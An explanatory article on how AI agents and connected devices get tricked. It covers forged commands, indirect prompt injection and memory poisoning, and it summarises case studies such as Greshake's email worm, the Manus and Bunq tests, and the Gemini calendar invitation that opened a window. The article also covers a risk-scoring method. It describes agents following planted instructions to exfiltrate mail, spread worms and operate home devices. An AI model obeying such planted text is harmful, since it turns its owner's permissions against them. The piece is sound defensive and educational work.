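# Malicious instructions and poisoned data in networked autonomous systems

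## How a machine comes to obey the wrong instruction

A networked autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information from sensors or a network, decides what to do, and does it without a person approving every step. Examples include home assistants, software agents, drones, warehouse robots and self-driving vehicles. Each acts with permissions someone gave it, such as permission to unlock a door, send a message or change a route. Anyone who can influence what the system takes in may be able to use those permissions without having been given them, and much of the security work on such systems is about preventing that.

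Many newer systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When the model chooses and carries out actions through tools or machinery, the whole system is called an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's working cycle. The agent receives a broad goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, calls tools or other programs, looks at the results, revises its plan, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on it far less often than it acts. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) includes memory in its definition of an agent. The agent updates a stored state after acting, so something it reads today can affect what it does next month.

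An imagined household agent reads its owner's mail and calendar, keeps notes on the family's habits, and controls the heating, the windows and the front door. On an ordinary morning it sees in the calendar that the owner will be out until six, turns the heating down, reads a message from a plumber who wants to come at two, and asks the owner whether to let him in. Giving agents access to mail and calendars is already fairly common. According to Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars.

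### Five failures

The agent can do the wrong thing in this house for five quite different reasons.

A machine may obey a forged command, which is one that the system accepts although its sender had no right to give it. For example, a neighbour with the owner's stolen password could use the app to tell the agent to unlock the front door. Strangers were hijacking connected devices with forged commands well before anyone attached a language model to them.

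An attacker may also hide an instruction in content that the agent reads for some other purpose. For example, the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, one message contains an instruction to unlock the door at noon, and the agent follows it.

An attacker can manipulate an agent with a false claim instead of a command. For example, if an email that imitates the gas company reports a leak in the building, the agent may open every window in January because that would be a reasonable response to a real leak.

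Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a system learns from, remembers or looks up. Poisoned stored data takes effect after a delay. For example, a message in March might lead an agent to note that the cleaner comes on Fridays and has no key, and in May the agent opens the door to a burglar it takes for the cleaner. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia describes the same pattern, in which an assistant recalls a false fact weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. He adds that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated it.

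A genuine command can also be dangerous. For example, an owner who is too warm at bedtime in a cold February tells the agent to turn the heating off and open the windows until further notice, then leaves for a week, and the pipes freeze. Syed and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old". In that case the agent misinterpreted the request, and the person who made it may have meant something sensible.

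Distinguishing these failures matters because a fix for one often does nothing for another. A better password stops the neighbour but not the line in the email, because the owner's own agent then sends the order to the door lock with valid credentials. A filter that searches mail for commands will pass the gas warning, which contains none. Authentication, which establishes who sent a message, does not help when the sender really is the owner. Attackers can also combine failures, for instance by getting the agent to store a hidden instruction in its notes.

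### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Hidden instructions are important now because of language models. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for them the day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them. That week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president.

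Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the model himself, as those Twitter users did. It is indirect when the text sits in content the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The indirect kind is worse for an agent's owner because the attacker needs no account or access to the system, and an innocent user sets off the attack by asking an ordinary question.

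*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect attacks. It sorted them by how the text arrives and by what it does. The text may be on a page that a search tool fetches, in an email, or in a snippet that a user copies and pastes without looking closely. Once the model has read it, the possible harms include data theft, fraud, remote control of the system, false summaries and loss of service.

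The researchers also tested the attack on an agent that could search, open web pages, read and send mail, consult an address book and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared material and had no access to real systems. One malicious email caused the agent to look up its owner's contacts and forward the email to them, so that it spread like a computer worm. In another test, the agent saved part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until a user asked it to read its notes of the last conversation, which brought the planted behaviour back. On Bing Chat, Microsoft's commercial search assistant, text on a web page could steer the model even when it was invisible to the reader. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but followed the same sort of prompt when it came from a web page.

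These demonstrations do not show how often such attacks succeed. Some were fragile. For example, planted comments that misled GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Syed and colleagues cite a later benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, with 1,054 test cases, in which planted instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. That failure rate would be far too high for a security control, though it comes from an old model and one test design.

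### One sequence of tokens

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types SQL where the website asks for a name. If the program pastes that text straight into a command, the visitor can read or destroy the records. The remedy is to use parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, never as part of the command. Processors offer similar protection by marking regions of memory as non-executable, so that nothing stored there can run as a program.

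In 2022, Willison hoped for something like this in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. He soon reported that an OpenAI model with two such slots was still vulnerable to injection through the data slot. By April 2023, he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the then-current architecture.

A model can obey a stranger's instruction because it processes all its input together. Before the household agent's model reads the morning's mail, the surrounding software joins the owner's standing instructions, today's request and the text of every message into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then runs the same computation over the whole sequence to produce the next token. The software can put labels around a stranger's text, but the labels are also tokens, so they influence the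 output without enforcing anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels and warnings useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Training adds to the problem, since chat models learn to follow instructions wherever they occur in the input.

The effect can occur without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated mail client on a small Microsoft model, told the model never to act on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

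The same team proposed a way to measure the weakness. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, instructions and data. Given a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short extra request, the separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over many examples. The probe sits among the data in one arrangement and among the instructions in the other. A model that merely glued its two inputs together would score zero, because it would receive the same text both times.

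Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the team built a test of 9,160 items around questions with one-word answers. For example, a model has to judge whether a business text is positive or negative, and the text contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the request when it should only have judged the text. The practical score is based on the questions a model answers when they are given as instructions. It is the share of those questions that the model doesn't answer when they appear in the data. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four in five of these questions when they appeared in the data.

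Those models are old, and the test was hard on them because it put the data in the user's message, which chat models are trained to answer. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though the model still carried out hundreds of requests it should have left alone. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models to 95.5%, but the share of requests they carried out when they were supposed to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. GPT-3.5 began with a better score than the more capable GPT-4, and *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger ones do both.

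Nobody yet knows whether this can be fully repaired. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C thinks there is a good chance it never will be, because a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions for a fix to enforce. Zverev and colleagues are more cautious. They say that experiments can never prove a repair impossible, and they expect one to need a new architecture. Not every planted instruction works. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since a model may read the planted text and carry on with the user's task.

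News from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem is going away. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as their human users. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, possibly because the collection repeated the same attack many times.

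### Borrowed permissions

An injection can do as much harm as the agent's permissions allow. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable, so he advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A planted line might make the household agent give its owner a false summary if the agent can only summarise mail, but could make it unlock the house if it also controls the lock.

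Noticing the attack late also helps little. TechRadar describes a test in which Salt Labs, a group of security researchers, emailed hidden instructions to Manus, a commercial agent with access to a Gmail account. Manus flagged the message as malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had already begun to follow the instructions when a separate safeguard intervened. When they disguised the instructions, their code ran before the warning reached the owner. The flaw has since been patched. Researchers have so far studied what agents read more than what they do. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, about 66% dealt mainly with input weaknesses and 4.7% with the misuse of tools and other failures of action.

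The household agent's security depends on everyone who can put something in front of it, which is more people than have a key.

| Who | How they reach the agent | What the owner wants them to control |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | App, voice, own calendar entries | Everything, short of serious harm |
| Guest | Voice inside the house | Perhaps the heating in one room |
| Any sender of mail | Messages and calendar invitations | Nothing |
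| Supplier | Updates, service messages, the software that connects the lock or the heating | The upkeep of its own product |
| Attacker | Any of these routes | Nothing |

An agent reads the descriptions of the tools it connects to, and those can carry instructions too. A malicious instruction can therefore come from the supplier, though most owners would think of the guest first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox flagged some MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol) as suspicious, and 22% of those contained prompt injection or poisoned tools.

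The sender of mail is the hardest entry to deal with. The owner wants the agent to read messages from strangers, because a new plumber or a child's new teacher has to be able to write. Those messages will often contain legitimate requests, such as moving an appointment or leaving a gate open, and the owner will want the agent to carry out some of them. Calendar invitations work the same way, and researchers have already used one to take control of devices in a home through Google's Gemini assistant.

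## Earlier cases of connected devices obeying strangers

The best-documented early attacks on connected devices used forged commands, and one or two ordinary checks would have stopped most of them. Someone securing an agent can copy some of those checks directly, but others work only for devices that don't need to accept input from strangers.

### Mirai, 2016

In 2016, many home routers, security cameras and video recorders accepted logins from anywhere on the internet through Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands into a distant machine. Many still had their factory username and password, which were often the same for every unit of a model, so anyone who knew the login for one camera could know it for thousands. The malicious software Mirai used this weakness to build a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines that take orders from an attacker. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*,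 Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed its history from sources including decoy devices, the released source code and a block of 4.7 million internet addresses on which they could watch it scan for devices.

A device infected with Mirai sent short probes to random addresses. When another device answered on a Telnet port, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked, Mirai reported the address and login to a server the attacker ran. A separate program then logged in, identified the device's system, and installed a matching copy of the malware. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down rival malware, and began scanning for more victims while it waited for commands. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai could log in again with the same password.

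The scanning began on 1 August 2016 from a single address. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and about 64,500 in its first 20 hours. In September the botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, and in late November it briefly reached 600,000.

Mirai's operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send one target so much traffic that it can no longer serve anyone else. On 21 September they hit the security blog Krebs on Security with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites by name, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation and disrupted the other sites incidentally. About 71% of a sample of the addresses that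 attacked Dyn matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may have taken part. By then, Mirai's source code had appeared on a public forum, and competing groups were running their own versions. The researchers counted 15,194 attacks in five months.

A different password on each device would have defeated Mirai's list of 62 passwords. Closing the Telnet port to the internet would have worked even better, since hardly anyone needs to log in to a camera that way. The paper recommends closing such ports by default and treats random passwords as only a first step. Random passwords would not have stopped the new version of Mirai behind the November peak, which got into routers through a flaw in the interface that internet providers use to manage them. Deutsche Telekom, one of the providers affected, could repair its customers' routers fairly quickly because it could update them automatically.

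### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

The small computers in a car's brakes, steering, locks and engine exchange messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus. In the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, these computers would act on a well-formed message even if it came from the wrong place. The car's radio was connected to both of its buses and to a cellular network. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that a stranger could use the radio to interfere with the brakes from anywhere in the United States.

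Valasek and Miller chose a remote attack because of an argument with the car industry over attacks that required physical access. In 2010 university researchers had affected a car's engine and brakes by injecting messages into its wiring, and critics replied that an attacker with physical access might as well cut a cable. Valasek and Miller got a similar response after they attacked a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection. Toyota said it focused on preventing attacks by wireless devices outside the vehicle.

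The researchers got into the Jeep through a service on its radio that lets programs communicate with one another. This service was open to the network. They first reached it over the car's Wi-Fi and later found that they could also reach it over the Sprint cellular network. They used the service to run their own code on the radio's main chip. That chip could not send messages to the brakes directly, because a second chip handled the connection to the car's wiring. So they replaced the second chip's firmware (its built-in software) with a version that would pass on any message they wanted.

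They could then work the locks and the turn signals. More dangerous actions, such as disabling the brakes, needed diagnostic messages like those a mechanic's equipment sends, and most of the car's computers ignore those above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. The Jeep also had a defence that the Toyota lacked. When the Toyota's brakes received both genuine and forged messages from the collision-prevention system, they acted on whichever arrived more often. In the same situation, the Jeep's brakes turned collision prevention off. Its parking system likewise shut down when forged steering messages contradicted the real ones. The researchers got round this by first silencing the genuine parking computer with a diagnostic message, so they could take full control of the steering only at low speed.

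Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive for *Wired* in which the researchers cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Fiat Chrysler had known about the open service since October 2014. It released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before the *Wired* article, and soon afterwards recalled 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), a filing with the US road safety regulator. A second filing, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), shows that almost 99% of the vehicles had received the fix two years later. Nobody is known to have used the flaw for a crime. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that the company said at the time that no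 one had unlawfully hacked any of its vehicles remotely.

The radio should have refused connections from outside the car. The patch fixed this, and when the researchers scanned the radio again, all eight ports that had been open were blocked. Sprint also blocked the relevant traffic on its network. Verifying that the second chip's new firmware came from the manufacturer would have stopped the attack halfway. Separate wiring for the brakes and steering would have kept a hijacked radio from reaching them, but a software patch couldn't add it.

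### The Burger King advert, 2017

In April 2017, Google Home speakers answered any voice that said "OK Google", including one on television. Burger King took advantage of this in a 15-second commercial that ended with a spokesperson saying "OK Google" and asking what the Whopper burger was (Price, 2017, *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*). Speakers in viewers' homes then read aloud from the Wikipedia entry on the Whopper.

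Burger King's advert was probably the first to trigger devices like Google Home on purpose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. Television had been triggering them by accident for months, and one news report led Amazon's Alexa speakers to order dollhouses.

Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reported that the answer to Burger King's question came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and that people had started to edit it. Members of the public could therefore change what a speaker said in someone else's home, and neither the speaker's owner nor Google had written the text it repeated.

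Within three hours of the broadcast, Google had stopped its devices from responding to the advert, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017). The speakers still answered when a real person asked the same question. Android Authority inferred that Google had registered the advert's sound so that its devices would ignore it, as Google already did with its own commercials. This fix was for one recording and would not necessarily have worked on the same words in another actor's voice.

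Google Home could not check whether a command came from an authorised voice, although some Android phones could already limit themselves to a particular one. Because this check would also stop guests from asking about the weather, it would make more sense to require it only for important actions. Hearing about a hamburger did people little harm, but a speaker that can spend money or open a door should not accept commands to do so from a television.

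### The Dallas sirens, 2017

The tornado sirens in Dallas sounded when they received the right radio signal. On the night of Friday 7 April 2017, someone sent that signal and set off all 156 sirens, although there was no storm. According to the city's statement, quoted in CultureMap Dallas' *Malfunction of Dallas tornado siren system triggered by mysterious hack*, the sirens started at 11:42 p.m. and the emergency office had shut the whole system down by 1:17 a.m.

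More than 4,400 emergency calls came in between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., about twice the average, according to The Next Web's *Hackers cause panic in Dallas by triggering 156 emergency sirens* (2017). Stopping the noise left Dallas with no working sirens the next day, with thunderstorms expected later that week. Stengle (2017) reported in *Not so silent night* that the head of the emergency office hoped to restore the sirens by Sunday and pointed residents to other alert systems.

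Nobody has given a full public account of how the intruder did it. A city official said the attack came entirely by radio and involved no breach of a computer system, according to Kastrenakes's *Hacker activated all Dallas emergency sirens with a radio signal*. The security company Duo thought the signal was probably a series of tones like those of a telephone keypad. Duo also wrote that someone had compromised the site of the control computers, which seems to conflict with the official's account. A week after the event, *Dallas Siren Attack* (2017), by the radio security company Bastille, noted that the city had never disclosed the exact method. The intruder may have worked out the signal, or may have used a replay attack, recording a genuine signal and sending it again.

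If the official was right, the sirens needed authentication, some proof in each message that the city had sent it. The proof would have to change from one message to the next, or a recording would work as well as the original. Murat Kantarcioglu, a data security expert at the University of Texas at Dallas, said in My9NJ's *Radio signals used to set off Dallas tornado sirens* that the system appeared to lack basic safeguards. The city later improved the sirens' security.

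### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Two recent cases suggest that manufacturers are still making many of the same mistakes.

Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre exploited this process on two four-legged and two humanoid models. The robots accepted only encrypted messages, but the keys were built into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July 2025. An attacker could log in just by encrypting one fixed word with those keys. If the attacker then sent code in place of the Wi-Fi name, the robot would run it with full control over the system.

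The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. They warned that an attacker could also steal data, block future updates, and have each infected robot attack others within Bluetooth range, creating a botnet. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models. Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and went public on 20 September after it stopped replying. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

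The robots did not each have their own secret, and neither did the cameras and routers that Mirai infected. The robots' software also failed to treat a Wi-Fi name strictly as a name, a fault that closely resembles the one that allows SQL injection.

In February 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warned that an outsider could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another Bluetooth flaw, in a version of the G1 humanoid, that gave a nearby attacker full control without any credentials. A compromised G1 could again attack others within range, though Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that the researcher had tried this on only two robots in one room.

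In the other case, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with the manufacturer's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. This gave him access to strangers' cameras, microphones and floor plans.

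Azdoufal had used his own genuine token. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the server that relays messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud. The server sorted messages by topic but did not restrict which topics a logged-in user could follow, so a user who requested every topic received everyone's messages. It authenticated users but lacked authorisation, a check on whether a user may reach a particular device. Brecher's *DJI Romo* (2026) reported that DJI fixed the main flaw on 11 February 2026, although Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) said that other problems remained. Unitree's cloud service had a similar gap. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree did not repair its check on which account owns which robot until July 2026, when the fix closed a route to other people's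 machines.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

| Case | What the device accepted | Missing check | Would the check help an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Factory passwords, from any internet address | Unique passwords, and no logins from the internet | Yes for its accounts, no for the mail it reads |
| Jeep Cherokee | Outside connections to the radio, and the radio's messages to the brakes | Blocking outside connections, verifying firmware, separating the radio from the brakes | Yes, especially separation |
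| Burger King advert | A wake phrase in any voice | Recognising the voice | Yes for spoken commands, no for text it reads |
| Dallas sirens | A radio signal, apparently from anyone | Fresh proof that the city sent it | Yes for orders to locks and other devices |
| Unitree robots | Messages under a shared key, and code in place of a Wi-Fi name | A separate key for each robot, and treating the name only as text | Yes for keys, but models have no reliable way to treat text only as data |
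| DJI Romo | One owner's token, for other people's vacuums | Checking which devices the token covers | Yes, for every account and device it uses |

An agent needs nearly all of these checks because it is a connected system with accounts, keys and software updates. A burglar can open a front-door lock that still has its factory password without tricking the language model in the household agent.

The Jeep case most resembles prompt injection. The Jeep's brakes acted on messages from the radio because the radio was a genuine part of the car. The household agent is also a genuine part of its system, so the door lock obeys its orders even when a planted email has prompted them. In both systems, a part that takes in outside material can also reach something dangerous. Cutting that route helps even after an attacker has taken over the part, so David C's advice to assume the worst would have helped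 the Jeep's designers too.

Mirai was also able to infect a great many devices because they shared a weakness. Many agents run on the same few language models, so a planted instruction that works on one may well work on others. The self-forwarding email in Greshake and colleagues' simulated tests suggests that such an attack could also spread by itself.

Household agents need a different remedy from these earlier devices. Camera owners lost nothing when a closed port kept strangers out, and Jeep drivers could still listen to the radio after it stopped accepting outside connections. A household agent, however, has to read strangers' text to do its job, and a password does not protect it from that text. Authenticating the mail would help a little by exposing some impostors, but it would not make the contents safe, since an attacker can send mail from his own genuine account.

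The Google speaker is an intermediate case. It has to hear everything in the room to detect its wake phrase, but it can ignore voices it should not obey, whereas an agent cannot summarise an email while ignoring its text.

Repairs are also harder to confirm in an agent. A password check gives a definite result, and Valasek and Miller could rerun their scan to confirm that the Jeep's ports had closed. But a model that resists a thousand planted instructions may still follow the next one. Even the robots' Wi-Fi flaw, which looks more like prompt injection, has a dependable fix that programmers already know.

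One of the Jeep's safeguards avoided this difficulty, since most of the car's computers rejected diagnostic messages at speed whether they came from a mechanic or an attacker. The household's lock could have a similar rule, such as staying shut while the family is away unless the owner confirms on a separate device. The door would then stay shut even if the agent followed the planted email's instructions.

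## Listing every input and ranking the risks

A rule that keeps a lock shut while the family is away is easy to write, but someone first has to notice that a stranger's email could lead the system to open the lock. To find such routes, the designer lists every channel into the system and notes who can put something into it, what the system could do after reading it, and how much harm the worst of those actions would do. The designer can then rank the routes and start with the worst.

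Part of the list for the household agent might look like this.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the agent could do next | Worst likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's app | The owner, or anyone with the password | Use any of its tools | Burglary |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Use any of its tools | Burglary, stolen correspondence |
| Calendar | The owner, and anyone who sends an invitation | Use any of its tools | Burglary, stolen correspondence |
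| Web pages | Site operators, commenters, advertisers | Use any of its tools | Burglary, stolen correspondence |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, and so anyone whose text it has read | Use any of its tools, perhaps weeks later | The same, and harder to trace |
| Indoor thermometer | Anyone who can warm or cool it | Change the heating | A large bill or frozen pipes |

The third column is repetitive because one model reads all the text and has access to every tool. A designer who thinks of the calendar as a place for appointments might write only "change appointments" in its row and leave out the front door, which the model can also control.

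Channels that don't look like messages are also easy to miss, such as payment descriptions, which anyone who can send money can write. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant in a digital bank's app. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put an instruction in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the instruction could make it deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

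A web page contains several input channels. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the planted instructions they collected were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code and descriptive data for search engines. The list therefore has to cover everything the software extracts from a page, including the hidden parts. It should also include the output of other agents, since anyone who can influence another agent can use it to pass on a message.

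### How an invitation opened a window

The most complete published example of this procedure concerns Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's mail and calendar and operate devices in the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted a standard for cybersecurity risks in cars to assess the risks to a private person who uses Gemini for everyday tasks. They hoped to change attitudes to language models as the Jeep attack had changed attitudes to connected cars.

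A central model in Gemini, called the orchestrator, receives the user's request, plans the steps, and passes them to specialised agents for things such as the calendar, mail and home devices. Google had limited this arrangement so that only the orchestrator could start an agent and no agent shared its working material. But every agent had to return its results to the orchestrator, and those results could contain text written by a stranger.

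The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions in the title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting, and that it lets an invitation appear without the user accepting it. They add that the stricter settings would not stop a former friend or a colleague whom the calendar already recognises.

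Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then read the event titles and returned them to the orchestrator. The planted title contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then have the home agent open the window. The victim thanked Gemini, and the window opened. The delay bypassed Google's limits because the orchestrator, not the calendar agent, started the home agent, just after a message from the real user.

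The researchers switched on a boiler and the lights in the same way. They ran all their experiments on their own accounts and in their own homes, but against the Gemini products the public was using. They list 14 scenarios in five classes and rate the risk of each.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text affects one conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
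| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text gets into Gemini's saved information | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Planted text read by one agent sets off another | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

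There is less evidence for some of these than for others. The researchers took the disinformation case from an earlier experiment by Johann Rehberger. They say an attacker could build the worm from their method of stealing emails, because stolen mail contains the addresses of further victims. But the video attack worked from both a calendar invitation and an email. In each case Gemini opened the Zoom app and joined the attacker's meeting.

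### Scoring the risks

Nassi and colleagues give each scenario an impact and a likelihood, then look up the risk in a table. They rate financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and use the worst of the four ratings as the impact. For example, a loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. A deleted meeting is a minor operational harm because the user can easily put it back.

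The likelihood is the mean of six ratings from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker:

- **Equipment:** an ordinary laptop or phone scores 3, and equipment that only a few organisations possess scores 0.
- **Expertise:** a layman scores 3, someone with a computing degree 2, a researcher with a doctorate in AI 1, and a team of experts 0.
- **Window of opportunity:** an attack that works at any time scores 3, and one that works about once a year scores 0.
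- **Knowledge:** public information scores 3, the victim's email address 2, the victim's password 1, and the internal workings of the assistant 0.
- **Preparation time:** less than a day scores 3, and up to a year scores 0.
- **User interaction:** no action by the victim scores 3, a frequent request such as reading out the day's meetings scores 2, and extensive help from the victim scores 0.

A mean of at least 2.4 counts as very likely, at least 1.8 as likely, at least 1.2 as moderately likely, at least 0.6 as unlikely, and anything lower as very unlikely. This matrix then gives the risk.

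| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Suppose the owner of the household agent wants to rate the chance that an invitation opens a window. He decides that the attacker needs a laptop (3), no special skill (3), no particular moment (3), an email address (2), less than a day (3), and a routine question from the victim (2). The mean is

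$$\frac{3+3+3+2+3+2}{6}\approx 2.67$$

which is very likely. He rates the impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, so the matrix gives a very high risk.

Nassi and colleagues rated the same attack slightly differently. They thought it needed someone with a computing degree, so they rated expertise at 2, which lowered the mean to 2.5, still very likely. They agreed that the danger from burglars was severe, but they rated the harm to privacy as critical because someone could photograph the resident at home through the open window. The worst harm decides the impact, so the risk became critical. It seems odd to rate photographs as worse than burglars, but the window would be near the top of the list either way.

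The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk, but their list of ratings puts ten of 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. The published figure would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because the paper's main table has separate rows for the two versions of the video attack. The rating for disinformation is also slightly inconsistent. The text describes its impact as minor, which would make it a medium risk, but the table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low. Neither slip changes the general picture, but both show that the ratings are judgements made by hand, which a second person should check.

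The formula itself has a more serious weakness. It averages the ratings, so five easy conditions can hide one that is nearly impossible to meet. An attack that required equipment available only to an intelligence agency, but was otherwise effortless, would score 3 on five conditions and 0 on the sixth. Its mean would be 2.5, the same as for the calendar invitation. Anyone who uses the method should check the lowest rating as well as the mean.

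The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. This makes it useful for ranking routes within one system, since a route that needs only an email address deserves attention before one that needs a password. None of the six ratings covers how often the model obeys the planted text or how many people are trying to attack it, so the score doesn't give the chance that a particular household will be attacked this year.

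### Google's changes and the second scoring

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and gave it 90 days to respond before they published. Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, improved its handling of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to detect planted instructions. It said these changes had reached all users before the paper came out, and that its staff had rerun the original attacks with many variations to confirm that the defences worked. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened a real window.

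The paper contains a second set of ratings, in which no risk is higher than medium. Readers could easily take this as a test of Google's changes, but the researchers did not run one. They assumed a set of five measures of their own:

- keep each agent's working material separate from the others';
- use fixed rules to check what goes into and comes out of each agent;
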